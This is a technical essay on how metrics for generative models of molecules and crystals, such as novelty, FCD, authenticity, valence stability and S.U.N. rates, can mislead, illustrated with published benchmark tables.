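Novelty can rise because a generator has learned the data badly. In *Adversarial Learned Molecular Graph Inference and Generation*, Pölsterl and Wachinger (2019) compared trained models with a generator that picks atoms and bonds at random and obeys only the valence limits. They calculated uniqueness and novelty as shares of all 10,000 requested molecules, so invalid molecules lowered both scores. Even so, the random generator had the third-best uniqueness, 60.9 per cent, and higher novelty than two trained models. One trained model's novelty was also high partly because it made molecules heavier than any in its training data.

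They also criticise the KL divergence. A generated value that never occurs in the real data adds nothing to the sum, so the divergence is the same whether such values are slightly wrong or absurd. They replace it with the Wasserstein distance. For one property, this amounts to sorting the real and generated values and averaging the gaps between matching positions. On a score built from this distance, where 1 is perfect, the random generator got 0.350 and NeVAE, a trained model that had looked only marginally better on the simple counts, got 0.457.

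Flam-Shepherd and colleagues gave four generators a harder test, using a mix of about 200,000 molecules of four kinds: very small, drug-like, candidate solar-cell materials, and polymers. The last row of the table is the Wasserstein distance between the real and generated molecular weights, where lower is better.

| Score | String model, SMILES | String model, SELFIES | JTVAE (graphs) | CGVAE (graphs) |
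|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 0.969 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Uniqueness | 0.996 | 0.989 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Novelty | 0.937 | 0.950 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Distance in molecular weight | 5.5 | 11.4 | 27.7 | 30.3 |

JTVAE made none of the very small molecules and CGVAE made none of the solar-cell materials, even though the first three rows favor graph models. This is a clear case of mode dropping. Uniqueness can't detect it, because a generator can produce thousands of different polymers and still miss every other kind of molecule.

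The SELFIES generator in *Score-Based Generative Models for Molecule Generation* (Gnaneshwar, Ramsundar and colleagues, 2022) is a more extreme case. Its validity and novelty were both 1.0, and its molecules were more diverse than a VAE's. But its FCD, where lower is better, was 39.84, compared with 0.09 for the VAE and 24.46 for a model that produced valid molecules only 7 per cent of the time.

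Distance from the data is not always a fault, since someone searching for a new kind of drug may want molecules unlike the known ones. Gnaneshwar and colleagues mention this possibility, though they also suspect that their model was too weak to learn the data. *Sample Efficient Generative Molecular Optimization with Joint Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a method that searches for molecules likely to bind to a cancer-related protein, and reports the highest FCD for its own method. In such a search, a high FCD only shows that the search has moved away from its starting data, so the molecules have to be judged by their predicted binding.

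### One extra carbon atom

Graph MCTS had high novelty and a poor FCD, but even a generator that does well on both may have learned nothing. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) showed this in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization* with a generator called AddCarbon. It takes a random training molecule, inserts the letter C at a random position in its SMILES string, and returns the result if it is valid and not in the training set.

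Aspirin is written CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O, where the lower-case letters are carbons in an aromatic ring. Adding a C at the front gives CCC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O, which is aspirin with one side chain longer by a carbon. GuacaMol's novelty score is based only on exact matches with the training set, so this molecule counts as new unless the training set includes it.

*An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, published notes on the paper, lists AddCarbon's scores as 1.000 for validity, 0.999 for uniqueness, 1.000 for novelty, 0.982 for KL and 0.871 for FCD. Among the trained and search-based generators, only SMILES LSTM has a better FCD score. Renz and colleagues blame a novelty measure that is "rather permissive".

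None of the five scores shows that AddCarbon's molecules are near copies of training molecules. One part of the KL score uses the similarity between neighbouring molecules, but it compares each molecule with others in its own set, not with the training set.

Similarity to the nearest training molecule would be a better test. Chemists usually measure it by dividing the number of distinct fragments two molecules share by the number found in either. If a molecule has 40 distinct fragments and adding a carbon replaces 4 of them with 4 new ones, the similarity is 36/44, or 0.82. If most of a generator's molecules are this close to a training molecule, the generator is probably making small edits to its training data.

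*Sample Efficient Generative Molecular Optimization with Joint Self-Improvement* reports this similarity together with scaffold novelty, the share of molecules whose scaffold (the ring systems and the links between them) does not occur in the training set. Scaffold novelty would not count the altered aspirin as new, because the extra carbon is in a side chain, but it would count a molecule with a carbon inserted into a link between two rings. Nearly every molecule from every method in that study was valid and novel in the ordinary sense, so those two scores could not rank the methods.

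Renz and colleagues recommend measuring the probability a model assigns to molecules held out from training. AddCarbon would score very poorly, since it assigns zero probability to any molecule that is not one carbon away from a training molecule. But this measure only works for models whose probabilities can be computed, which rules out most GANs.

They also examined generators that search for molecules with high predicted activity, and found the opposite fault. They split the known data in half, trained one classifier on each half, and let the search use only the first classifier. Its score kept rising, while the second classifier's score lagged behind and sometimes fell. Many of the top-scoring molecules contained groups that were reactive or impractical to make. The search had learned the quirks of one scoring network, as image generators do when trained to minimise FID.

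### Copying and the authenticity score

AddCarbon changes its molecules, but a generator can also get near-perfect scores by replaying its training set unchanged. If the evaluator uses the training set as reference data, a full replay has a precision and recall of 1 and an FID of 0. With fresh reference data, a replay still scores about as well as a perfect generator would, because the training set is itself a sample from P.

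Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021) proposed a separate measure for this in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* They call it authenticity, and it accompanies α-precision and β-recall, versions of precision and recall that ignore the least typical samples. To test a generated point $y_j$, find its closest training point, $x_{i^*}$, and then the distance from $x_{i^*}$ to its own closest neighbour in the training set. The generated point counts as a copy if it is at least as close to $x_{i^*}$ as that neighbour is:

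$$\text{authenticity} = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[\lVert y_j - x_{i^*}\rVert \le \min_{l \ne i^*}\lVert x_{i^*} - x_l\rVert\right]$$

If 0, 1, 2, 10 and 11 are the training data in the example with nine numbers, every training point is 1 away from its nearest neighbour. The generated points 0.5, 1.2 and 1.5 are all closer than that to a training point, so they count as copies. Only 5 is authentic, so the score is 1/4.

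In a 2020 competition, 16 entrants generated artificial intensive-care records, and the organisers judged them by how well predictive models trained on those records performed. The winning entry was just the real records with random noise added. When Alaa and colleagues re-scored the entries, the winner had competitive precision and recall but was among the least authentic. Testing how useful data are for training therefore doesn't detect copying either.

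However, a low authenticity score does not prove copying. A perfect generator produces more data from the same distribution, yet in large samples at least half of its points fail the test. A point fails exactly when it and its closest training point are each other's nearest neighbours. For a perfect generator, the probability of this in large samples is the volume of one ball divided by the volume of the region covered by two equal balls, each centred on the other's surface. This is 2/3 on a line and approaches 1/2 in many dimensions, where the balls barely overlap.

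A perfect generator would therefore have an authenticity of only 1/3 on a line and a little under 1/2 in many dimensions. Nishankar and colleagues found that 48 per cent of new brain scans from other patients looked like copies, which fits this calculation.

Alaa and colleagues trained a privacy-protecting GAN on the records of 99,557 Brazilian COVID-19 patients, and at one setting its authenticity was 0.4. They take this to mean that 60 per cent of patients may have had personal information exposed, but a generator that copied nobody could score about the same. Scoring real records kept out of training would supply the missing baseline and show how much of the 60 per cent is due to copying.

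*Mixed-Type Tabular Data Synthesis with Score-based Diffusion in Latent Space* (2023), which introduces a generator for tabular data, reports that authenticity and β-recall moved in opposite directions. Their sum was nearly constant across models, so the paper advises against using them together. The definitions suggest that this happens because a generated record that lands close to a real one raises β-recall and lowers authenticity. Work on synthetic tables still uses all three of Alaa and colleagues' scores, for example *TVineSynth* (2025), which tries to balance privacy against usefulness.

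Authenticity would probably flag much of AddCarbon's output, since each molecule differs by one atom from its parent in the training set. It would miss some, because chemists often make series of closely related molecules, so another training molecule may be just as close to the parent.

### Errors in the valence check

Some generators produce the position of every atom in space as well as the bonds. Researchers usually train them on GEOM-Drugs, the drug-like part of a dataset by Axelrod and Gómez-Bombarelli (2022) that contains 37 million computed three-dimensional shapes for over 450,000 molecules. The standard check is molecule stability, the share of generated molecules in which every atom has an allowed valence. The list of allowed valences comes from the training data.

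Nikitin, Dunn and colleagues (2025) found in *GEOM-drugs revisited* that the list was wrong. The error came from aromatic bonds, the shared bonds in rings such as benzene, which programs often count as 1.5. Each carbon in benzene has two of them and a single bond to hydrogen, so its valence is 1.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 4. The code of an influential model called MiDi rounded 1.5 down to 1, which gave a valence of 3.

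The same code apparently built the list of allowed valences, so the list included 3 for neutral carbon and 2 for neutral nitrogen. A molecule with a carbon missing one bond therefore passed as valid. Later projects reused the code, including the error.

Restoring the value of 1.5 for each aromatic bond isn't enough. A carbon shared by two fused benzene rings has three aromatic bonds, which add up to 4.5, although its true valence is 4. Nikitin and colleagues therefore count an atom's aromatic bonds separately and list which other bonds it may have alongside them. They re-scored 5,000 molecules from each of six models.

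| Model | Stability as first reported | Aromatic bonds as 1.5, old list | Corrected stability | Valid and in one piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQGAT-Diff | 0.935 | 0.451 | 0.899 | 0.834 |
| JODO | 0.981 | 0.517 | 0.963 | 0.879 |
| Megalodon-quick | 0.961 | 0.496 | 0.944 | 0.900 |
| SemlaFlow | 0.980 | 0.608 | 0.969 | 0.920 |
| FlowMol2 | 0.959 | 0.594 | 0.944 | 0.746 |
| Megalodon-flow | 0.990 | 0.632 | 0.987 | 0.948 |

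The correction lowers stability by only 0.3 to 3.6 percentage points, but JODO's failure rate almost doubles, from 1.9 to 3.7 per cent, and the model falls behind SemlaFlow. The ranking otherwise barely changes. The last column changes the comparison more. FlowMol2 and Megalodon-quick have the same corrected stability, but a quarter of FlowMol2's molecules are invalid or in separate pieces, compared with a tenth of Megalodon-quick's.

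The reference data had faults too. In 0.18 per cent of GEOM-Drugs, the program that computed the molecules' shapes had broken them apart, leaving, for example, hydrogen atoms with no bonds. So few bad examples would hardly affect a trained model, but a single one can add an impossible valence to the list of allowed valences.

Scoring real molecules can reveal a check that is too strict. One common test looks up whether the distance between two atoms is right for a bond. In GEOM-Drugs, 86.5 per cent of atoms pass, but only 2.8 per cent of molecules do, because a molecule fails if any of its atoms fails. *Generating Physically Consistent Molecules with Energy-Based Models* (2026) tests a procedure that infers the bonds from the atoms' positions and then checks valence. It passes 88.2 per cent of real molecules. The rest fail mainly because the procedure gives some atoms too many bonds, usually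 in molecules with charged atoms. A score of 95 per cent on this test would not mean that a generator's molecules were better than real ones.

Correct valences also don't guarantee a plausible shape. Nikitin and colleagues measured how much energy each valid molecule loses when its atoms move to the nearest resting position, using the same physical approximation that produced GEOM-Drugs. The average loss was close to 0 for real molecules, 11.1 kilocalories per mole for EQGAT-Diff and 91.0 for SemlaFlow, although SemlaFlow scores much higher than EQGAT-Diff on stability. These losses also depend on the approximation, since even the real molecules lost 16.4 on average with MMFF, a faster and cruder method used in earlier studies.

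## Crystal generators that pass the structural check and miss the data

A valence check requires a program to know which atoms share a bond. There is no single way to decide this for crystals, so researchers who generate them use cruder rules. In 2021, *Crystal Diffusion Variational Autoencoder for Periodic Material Generation*, by Xie, Fu and colleagues, proposed two such rules, along with versions of precision and recall for crystals. Many later papers report these scores. In the original results, a generator can have a near-perfect score on one measure and a score close to zero on another.

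### A crystal as a repeating cell

The atoms in a crystal repeat in three directions without end, so a program has to store only one repeating box, the unit cell. It records the element of each atom in the box, the position of each atom, and the lattice, which consists of the three vectors $l_1$, $l_2$ and $l_3$ along the edges of the box. An atom at position $x$ also appears at

$$x + k_1 l_1 + k_2 l_2 + k_3 l_3$$

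for all whole numbers $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$, including negative ones.

Perovskites, a family of materials with the formula ABX₃, are a simple example. In the ideal form, the unit cell is a cube with A atoms at the corners, a B atom in the centre and X atoms in the middle of the faces. Neighbouring cubes share their corners and faces, so each cell holds one A, one B and three X atoms. In strontium titanate, SrTiO₃, A is strontium, B is titanium and X is oxygen.

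Xie and colleagues used three datasets and kept a fifth of each for testing. Perov-5 contains 18,928 perovskites, which share one basic arrangement but differ in their elements. Carbon-24 contains 10,153 structures that all consist of carbon but differ in arrangement. MP-20 contains 45,231 crystals with up to 20 atoms per cell. It spans 89 elements and includes most of the known inorganic materials with cells of that size.

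### Two validity checks and two fingerprints

Structural validity is the share of generated crystals whose atoms are all more than 0.5 ångström apart. Compositional validity depends only on the chemical formula. The program SMACT takes the electric charges each element can have and checks whether any combination adds up to zero. Strontium titanate passes with strontium at +2, titanium at +4 and three oxygens at −2 each.

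Precision and recall also need a measure of how alike two crystals are. Xie and colleagues use two fingerprints, each a list of numbers that describes one aspect of a crystal. *Crys-JEPA*, a 2026 paper on screening generated crystals, describes the structure fingerprint, CrystalNN, as local. It records how many neighbours each atom has and what kind of surroundings they form.

The composition fingerprint, Magpie, uses the chemical formula but not the atoms' positions. It looks up properties of each element, such as atomic number, radius and melting temperature, and records the mean, range and similar statistics for each property. Table salt contains elements 11 and 17, and potassium fluoride contains elements 19 and 9. Both have a mean atomic number of 14, but the range is 6 for table salt and 10 for potassium fluoride.

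Let $d_s$ be the distance between the structure fingerprints of two crystals and $d_c$ the distance between their composition fingerprints. A real crystal $x_i$ and a generated crystal $y_j$ match if both distances are below fixed thresholds, $\delta_s$ and $\delta_c$. With N test crystals and M generated ones,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[d_s(x_i,y_j)<\delta_s \text{ and } d_c(x_i,y_j)<\delta_c \text{ for some } i\right]$$

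$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[d_s(x_i,y_j)<\delta_s \text{ and } d_c(x_i,y_j)<\delta_c \text{ for some } j\right]$$

A generated crystal matches a test crystal only if both distances between them are small. A generated crystal with the arrangement of one test crystal and the elements of another matches neither, because Xie and colleagues did not consider such a resemblance meaningful. They also did not require an exact match, because there are so many possible materials that every generator would then have had a recall near zero.

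The thresholds are 0.2 for structure and 4 for composition on Perov-5 and Carbon-24, and 0.4 and 10 on MP-20. They replace the nearest-neighbour balls used for images. Since the thresholds are the same for every crystal, an isolated crystal doesn't get an oversized ball and there is no k to choose, but somebody has to choose the thresholds. (Papers on crystals call these scores coverage precision and coverage recall. They are different from the coverage score of Naeem and colleagues.)

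Xie and colleagues also used the Wasserstein distance to compare real and generated crystals on simple properties, including density and the number of different elements in each crystal.

### Four disagreements in the 2021 table

The table below gives part of their results, with the first four scores in per cent. G-SchNet was designed for molecules and places atoms one at a time without a repeating cell, so Xie and colleagues fitted a box around its finished output. Their modified version, P-G-SchNet, takes a lattice from the training data and fills it with atoms. Cond-DFC-VAE generates three-dimensional density maps and works only for cubic crystals.

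| Generator and dataset | Structural validity | Compositional validity | Recall | Precision | Distance in number of elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-SchNet, Perov-5 | 99.92 | 98.79 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.037 |
| Cond-DFC-VAE, Perov-5 | 73.60 | 82.95 | 73.92 | 10.13 | 0.837 |
| CDVAE, Perov-5 | 100.0 | 98.59 | 99.45 | 98.46 | 0.063 |
| G-SchNet, MP-20 | 99.65 | 75.96 | 38.33 | 99.57 | 0.641 |
| P-G-SchNet, MP-20 | 77.51 | 76.40 | 41.93 | 99.74 | 0.623 |
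| CDVAE, MP-20 | 100.0 | 86.70 | 99.15 | 99.49 | 1.432 |

On Perov-5, G-SchNet has almost the same structural validity as CDVAE and does slightly better on compositional validity and the number of elements. By any one of these measures, the two generators are about equal. But only 23 of G-SchNet's 10,000 crystals match a test crystal, and together they cover about 7 of the roughly 3,800 crystals in the test set.

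Xie and colleagues also report the average distance from each test crystal to the nearest generated one. For G-SchNet, the average is 1.0 in composition, well below the threshold of 4, but 0.60 in structure, three times the threshold. G-SchNet had learned which elements perovskites contain but arranged them incorrectly.

G-SchNet's high structural validity came partly from how Xie and colleagues chose the box. They chose it after the model had placed all the atoms, so that the repeated copies would not collide. As with molecules written in SELFIES, a near-perfect score is therefore weak evidence of what the generator learned.

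On MP-20, G-SchNet also has high precision, slightly above CDVAE's. Someone who saw only validity and precision would conclude that it makes sound, realistic crystals, which may be true of most of them. But its recall is 38.33 per cent, so mode dropping leaves about 5,600 of the roughly 9,000 test crystals without a match among its samples.

G-SchNet's precision is 0.23 per cent on Perov-5 and 99.57 per cent on MP-20, and the difference probably has more to do with the datasets than with the generator. MP-20 has looser thresholds and a far more varied test set, so almost any reasonable arrangement of atoms is close to some crystal in it. The crystals in Perov-5 all have much the same structure, so a generator that fails to reproduce that structure matches none of them.

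P-G-SchNet has the highest precision of any generator on MP-20, at 99.74 per cent, yet 22.49 per cent of its crystals contain atoms that are almost on top of each other. At least 22 per cent of its crystals therefore fail the structural check and still count as close to a real crystal. One colliding pair in a cell of up to 20 atoms probably changes the structure fingerprint by less than the threshold. Xie and colleagues attribute the collisions to the difficulty of adding atoms one by one inside a box of fixed size.

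CDVAE scores near 100 per cent on structural validity, precision and recall, but it matches the number of elements per crystal worse than either version of G-SchNet because it tends to put too many elements into each crystal. Its Wasserstein distance on this measure is 1.432. For comparison, if four real crystals have 2, 3, 3 and 4 elements and four generated ones have 3, 4, 5 and 6, the distance is (1 + 1 + 2 + 2)/4, or 1.5.

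Precision doesn't detect this fault because a crystal with an extra element can still have a composition fingerprint within the threshold. The average CDVAE crystal has a composition distance of 4.0 from its nearest test crystal, below the threshold of 10. Xie and colleagues suspect that the errors arise because CDVAE draws its starting codes from a bell curve, while real materials form uneven clusters. For instance, MP-20 has many lithium compounds because the database it was drawn from began with battery research.

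G-SchNet matches the real crystals more closely than CDVAE in number of elements, but that doesn't make it the better generator. Its distance from the real crystals in density is 3.03 grams per cubic centimetre, compared with 0.69 for CDVAE.

Cond-DFC-VAE has high recall and low precision on Perov-5, the opposite of G-SchNet on MP-20. About 1,000 of its 10,000 crystals match a test crystal, and together those 1,000 cover about 2,800 test crystals. By the published definition, each matching crystal must therefore cover nearly three test crystals on average, so the thresholds are generous even on Perov-5, where they are stricter.

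### What the validity checks let through and wrongly reject

The 0.5 ångström rule catches only extreme overlaps between atoms, so diamond squeezed to half its normal spacing would pass. The rule also sets no maximum distance, so atoms too far apart to hold together would pass.

The charge check has the opposite problem of rejecting real crystals. SMACT's original version passed only about half of those in MP-20, although most of them have been made in laboratories. Many of the failures were alloys, because metals can mix in almost any proportion without balancing charges. Xie and colleagues therefore changed the check to accept every formula made entirely of metals. This raised the pass rate to 91.13 per cent, but a generator that mixed metals at random would now have a compositional validity of 100 per cent.

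The remaining failures include well-known materials such as magnetite, Fe₃O₄, which contains iron with two charges, +2 and +3. The four oxygens contribute −8, so if all three iron atoms must have the same charge, each would need +8/3, which no list of charges includes. *LeMat-GenBench* (2025), a benchmark for crystal generators, attributes the high rejection rate largely to such fixed charges and to metallic structures.

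*LeMat-GenBench* replaced the SMACT check with a new one. SMACT passes 82.7 per cent of LeMat-Bulk, a large collection of crystals, and the new check passes 94.3 per cent. The crystals that only the new check accepts make up 12.6 per cent of the collection, and many are compounds of rare-earth and related elements. Those that only SMACT accepts make up 1.0 per cent. A higher pass rate on known crystals is a good sign but is not enough to show that the new check is better, since a check that accepted every formula would pass 100 per cent.

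A generator that matched the real data perfectly would have a compositional validity of about 91 per cent on MP-20 and 98.60 per cent on Perov-5. P-G-SchNet reached 99.13 per cent on Perov-5, higher than the real crystals, but its recall was 0.37 per cent.

Hadži Veljković, Rosenthal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Crystalite*, a paper on a fast crystal generator, that very high compositional validity usually signals overfitting. The evidence in their own comparison is mixed. ADiT (90.15 per cent compositional validity) made far fewer new crystals than MatterGen (83.72 per cent), but CrystalDiT (67.28 per cent) made as few as ADiT.

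Copying the training data would also give a score of only about 91 per cent. A generator that scores well above that probably favours simple formulas with balanced charges, just as image generators can exceed the precision of real photographs by favouring typical pictures.

### Five years of scores near the ceiling

*Topology-Stratified Materials Discovery with A Flow-Based Generative Model* (Zhou, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) collects scores for twelve generators on MP-20, including the paper's own. Most of the figures come from the original papers, and ten of the generators have values for precision, recall and the number of elements.

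| Score on MP-20 | Worst generator | Best generator |
|---|---|---|
| Structural validity | 94.32% | 100% |
| Compositional validity | 80.44% | 91.30% |
| Recall | 96.58% | 99.73% |
| Precision | 96.72% | 99.86% |
| Distance in density | 1.14 | 0.083 |
| Distance in number of elements | 1.432 | 0.078 |

CDVAE, the oldest generator in the group, dates from 2021 and is within 0.6 points of the best on both precision and recall. Since then, the distance between the generated and real distributions of the number of elements per crystal has fallen by a factor of 18, an improvement that precision and recall don't measure.

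Part of the reason is the loose threshold. The average CDVAE crystal on MP-20 is a structural distance of 0.19 from its nearest test crystal. Many of its crystals would probably fail at the threshold of 0.2 used for the other two datasets, but nearly all of them pass at the MP-20 threshold of 0.4. Scores still differ between generators on Carbon-24, where the threshold is 0.2. In *Transformer-Enhanced Variational Autoencoder for Crystal Structure Prediction*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report that their generator has a recall of 100 per cent on Carbon-24 but a precision of 78.62 per cent, against 97.27 per cent for the earlier DiffCSP.

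*MiAD* (2025), which presents another generator, reports that modern models often differ by less than 1 per cent on validity and coverage. It also reports that the MP-20 training set gets nearly optimal values when scored as if a generator had produced it. These scores therefore can't detect copying, which is one reason many papers now emphasise the share of crystals that are stable, unique and novel.

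Recall and precision also depend on the number of samples. With fixed thresholds, adding generated crystals can raise recall but never lower it, and adding test crystals can raise precision. Sultanov, Crivello and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Score-Based Models for Generating Stable Structures with Adaptive Crystal Cells*, generated 1,000 crystals per model after removing the least symmetric crystals from MP-20. CDVAE's recall was 86.2 per cent, compared with 99.15 per cent at 10,000 samples, while 1,000 real crystals reached 96.8 per cent. A comparison at 1,000 samples therefore shows a gap between CDVAE and real data that disappears at 10,000.

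Sultanov and colleagues also computed a Fréchet distance from the structure fingerprints. It was 0.012 for the real crystals, 0.102 for their own generator and 0.199 for CDVAE. Their generator was helped by being given the formula and symmetry of real test crystals. Precision based on the same kind of data was 99.8, 97.2 and 98.2 per cent, in the same order. The Fréchet distance was more informative here because it separated real crystals from generated ones much more clearly.

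The standard scores also miss symmetry. Many real crystals look the same after certain rotations or reflections, and only 2.23 per cent of the crystals in MP-20 belong to the group called P1, which has no symmetry beyond the repetition of the cell. *SymADiT* (Karmush, Brandenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67 per cent of the crystals generated by MatterGen were P1, as were more than 98 per cent of those from ADiT and CrystalDiT. Yet structural validity was 100 per cent for MatterGen, 99.56 per cent for ADiT and 97.82 per cent for CrystalDiT.

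DiffCSP's share was 70.60 per cent, although its precision and recall in the other comparison are both above 99.7 per cent. Moving an atom slightly off its ideal position destroys the symmetry but leaves its neighbours in nearly the same places, so a local fingerprint would hardly change. A small correction could therefore repair some of these crystals.

### One name, several definitions

*Symmetry-Aware Bayesian Flow Networks for Crystal Generation* (2025) still uses the 2021 checks and thresholds, and calls the results proxy metrics. *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* (2025), a review, describes the field's computational scores as only indirect proxies for the quality of generated crystals. Other papers have kept the scores' names but changed the rules.

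*Zatom-1* (2026), on a model for both molecules and materials, adds a minimum cell volume of 0.1 cubic ångström to the structural check. A cube of that volume has sides of 0.46 ångström, so the rule rejects only cells that have practically collapsed. The paper's charge check also requires positively charged elements to have a lower electronegativity, or weaker pull on electrons, than negatively charged ones.

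*FamilySpace* (2026) applies the same two limits, on spacing and volume, but only after a program called MatterSim has moved the atoms to a resting position. Overlapping atoms repel each other strongly, so this step can separate them before the check. The score therefore depends on both the generator and MatterSim, and it isn't comparable with a score for crystals checked without this step.

*Open Materials Generation with Stochastic Interpolants* (2025), which introduced the generator OMatG, found that a new version of the SMACT software changed compositional validity by several per cent, and recomputed the values for every model with version 3.0. A change of that size matters when the generators in a table differ by only a few points.

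Three comparisons from 2026 show how much scores for one generator can vary between papers. Each cell gives structural validity, then compositional validity, on MP-20 in per cent.

| Generator | Zhou and colleagues | Hadži Veljković and colleagues | Karmush and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatterGen | 100.0 / 82.60 | 99.78 / 83.72 | 100.0 / 83.58 |
| FlowMM | 96.85 / 83.19 | 93.03 / 83.15 | 99.23 / 82.19 |
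| CrystalDiT | not included | 77.82 / 67.28 | 97.82 / 84.34 |
| OMatG | 99.64 / 87.02 | not included | 99.13 / 94.52 |

MatterGen's scores barely change between papers, but CrystalDiT's structural validity differs by 20 points. This could be because Hadži Veljković and colleagues reject malformed crystals, such as those with implausible cell angles, before measuring any distances. The papers may also have scored different sets of crystals. OMatG's compositional validity is higher in Karmush and colleagues' table, possibly because they retrained the model from scratch. At 94.52 per cent, it is higher than that of the real crystals.

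Karmush and colleagues still remove crystals that fail the structural check before testing the rest for duplicates and novelty. They keep crystals that fail only the charge check, because about a tenth of the real training crystals would fail it too.

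## Twelve crystal generators and one composite score

The 2021 scores measure how closely generated crystals resemble known ones. People searching for new materials want crystals that are not yet in any database and would hold together if made. *LeMat-GenBench*, published in December 2025 and revised since, scores generators for this purpose. It evaluated 2,500 crystals from each of twelve generators trained on MP-20, except CrystalFormer, for which only 1,000 were available. It compared them with LeMat-Bulk, a reference set of about 5 million crystals that combines several large databases.

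Each crystal first has to pass a validity filter, which is stricter than the 0.5 ångström rule. Atoms must be more than 0.7 ångström apart, the density must lie between 0.01 and 25 grams per cubic centimetre, and the charges must be able to balance under the benchmark's own check. The filter also limits the size of the unit cell. The squeezed diamond that passes the 2021 rule would fail this filter, because its density would be about 28 grams per cubic centimetre. Seven of the twelve generators produced more than 90 per cent valid crystals. For LLaMat3-CIF, a language model that writes crystals as text files, the figure was 15.4 per cent.

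### Energy above the convex hull

A valid crystal may still be unstable, because its atoms could lower their energy by rearranging into other materials. For example, a compound with two sodium atoms for every chlorine atom would have a higher energy than a mixture of table salt and pure sodium, so it would tend to break up into them.

The usual measure of stability starts from the formation energy, which is the energy of a crystal minus the energy of the same atoms as pure elements, divided by the number of atoms. The next step is to find the mixture of known materials that has the same overall proportions of elements and the lowest energy. The energy above the convex hull is the crystal's formation energy minus that of the mixture:

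$$E_{\text{hull}} = E - \min_{\lambda}\sum_j \lambda_j E_j \qquad\text{with}\qquad \sum_j \lambda_j c_j = c,\quad \sum_j \lambda_j = 1,\quad \lambda_j \ge 0$$

$E$ and $c$ are the formation energy and the element proportions of the new crystal, $E_j$ and $c_j$ are those of known material $j$, and $\lambda_j$ is the share of the atoms that go into material $j$. The name comes from a plot of energy against composition, where the lowest-energy mixtures form a convex boundary underneath all the known materials.

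Suppose the only known compound of elements A and B is AB, with a formation energy of −1.0 electronvolts (eV) per atom, and a generator proposes A₃B at −0.45 eV per atom. The four atoms of A₃B could instead form one unit of AB and two atoms of pure A. Half the atoms would then be at −1.0 and half at 0, for an average of −0.5. A₃B is therefore 0.05 eV per atom above the hull.

*LeMat-GenBench* counts a crystal as stable if this value is zero or below, and as metastable if it is above zero but no more than 0.1 eV per atom. Diamond, for example, is metastable because it has a higher energy than graphite but doesn't turn into graphite under normal conditions. The 0.1 eV limit is a rule of thumb. A crystal within it may have no energy barrier to keep it from changing into something else, in which case it isn't truly metastable.

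Formation energy alone would be a poor guide. Crystal-GFN, which was trained with a reward for low formation energy, had the lowest average formation energy of the twelve generators, at −1.34 eV per atom. It also had the highest average energy above the hull, at 2.05 eV per atom, because the elements in its crystals could form much more stable compounds.

Chemists normally calculate these energies with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical method that is too slow for tens of thousands of crystals. The benchmark instead averages the results of three neural networks trained to imitate DFT. Each network has its own hull, built from the energies it computes for the reference crystals, so some of its errors cancel. On reference crystals with known DFT energies, using these hulls raised the F1 score for detecting crystals within 0.01 eV of the hull from 0.66 to 0.81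 for one network and from 0.67 to 0.83 for another.

### The S.U.N. and M.S.U.N. rates

The S.U.N. rate is the share of generated crystals that are stable, unique and novel all at once. The benchmark computes it as a sequence of filters. It starts with the valid crystals, keeps the stable ones, removes duplicates, and then removes every crystal that matches one in LeMat-Bulk. It divides the number left by the number submitted, so invalid crystals count as failures:

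$$\text{S.U.N.} = \frac{\text{number of crystals left after all the filters}}{\text{number of crystals submitted}}$$

The M.S.U.N. rate does the same for metastable crystals. Of MatterGen's 2,500 crystals, 900 were valid and metastable, 887 of these were unique, and 395 of those were novel, so its M.S.U.N. rate is 395/2,500, or 15.8 per cent.

The table lists six of the twelve generators, followed by four comparison sets that did not come from trained generators. All figures are percentages except the Fréchet distance, where lower is better. This distance uses the FID formula, with features from the energy networks and LeMat-Bulk as the reference data.

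| Source of the crystals | Novel | Stable | Metastable | S.U.N. | M.S.U.N. | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatterGen | 70.5 | 0.5 | 36.0 | 0.1 | 15.8 | 2.13 |
| DiffCSP | 66.2 | 1.1 | 32.2 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 2.25 |
| PLaID++ | 24.2 | 6.4 | 67.6 | 0.9 | 7.8 | 2.69 |
| WyFormer | 66.4 | 0.2 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 1.55 |
| LLaMat2-CIF | 30.0 | 0.4 | 35.7 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.23 |
| Crystal-GFN | 51.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 43.17 |
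| Alexandria (database) | 0.0 | 0.6 | 29.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.31 |
| Crystals already made | 3.7 | 2.2 | 63.2 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Random enumeration | 94.5 | 0.1 | 15.8 | 0.1 | 14.1 | 2.93 |
| Ion substitution | 1.4 | 7.5 | 78.9 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 2.04 |

Three different generators rank first, depending on the score. PLaID++, a language model trained with feedback on stability, leads the twelve on stability and S.U.N. But only 24.2 per cent of its crystals are novel, and it produces more duplicates than most of the others. MatterGen, a diffusion model, has the highest novelty and the highest M.S.U.N. rate. LLaMat2-CIF has the best Fréchet distance, but 98 per cent of its crystals fail at least one of the M.S.U.N. filters.

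As in drug discovery, a low Fréchet distance is not the goal here. It isn't a reliable guide to realism either, since crystals that chemists have already made score worse than ten of the twelve generators. When the features come from one energy network instead of three, LLaMat2-CIF drops to fourth and DiffCSP++, a version of DiffCSP with built-in symmetry, comes first.

The S.U.N. column is based on very few crystals. PLaID++'s 0.9 per cent corresponds to 22 crystals, the runner-up has 7, and MatterGen has 2. PLaID++'s lead is probably real, but the order of the rest could easily change with another sample.

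Even among crystals that chemists have already made, only 2.2 per cent pass the strict stability test. Only 7.5 per cent of the ion-substitution set pass, although all of its crystals were selected because earlier DFT calculations placed them exactly on the hull. The benchmark's reference set contains more competing materials than the earlier one did. The benchmark's energy estimates also differ from DFT by about 0.011 eV per atom on average, which matters a great deal when the limit is exactly zero.

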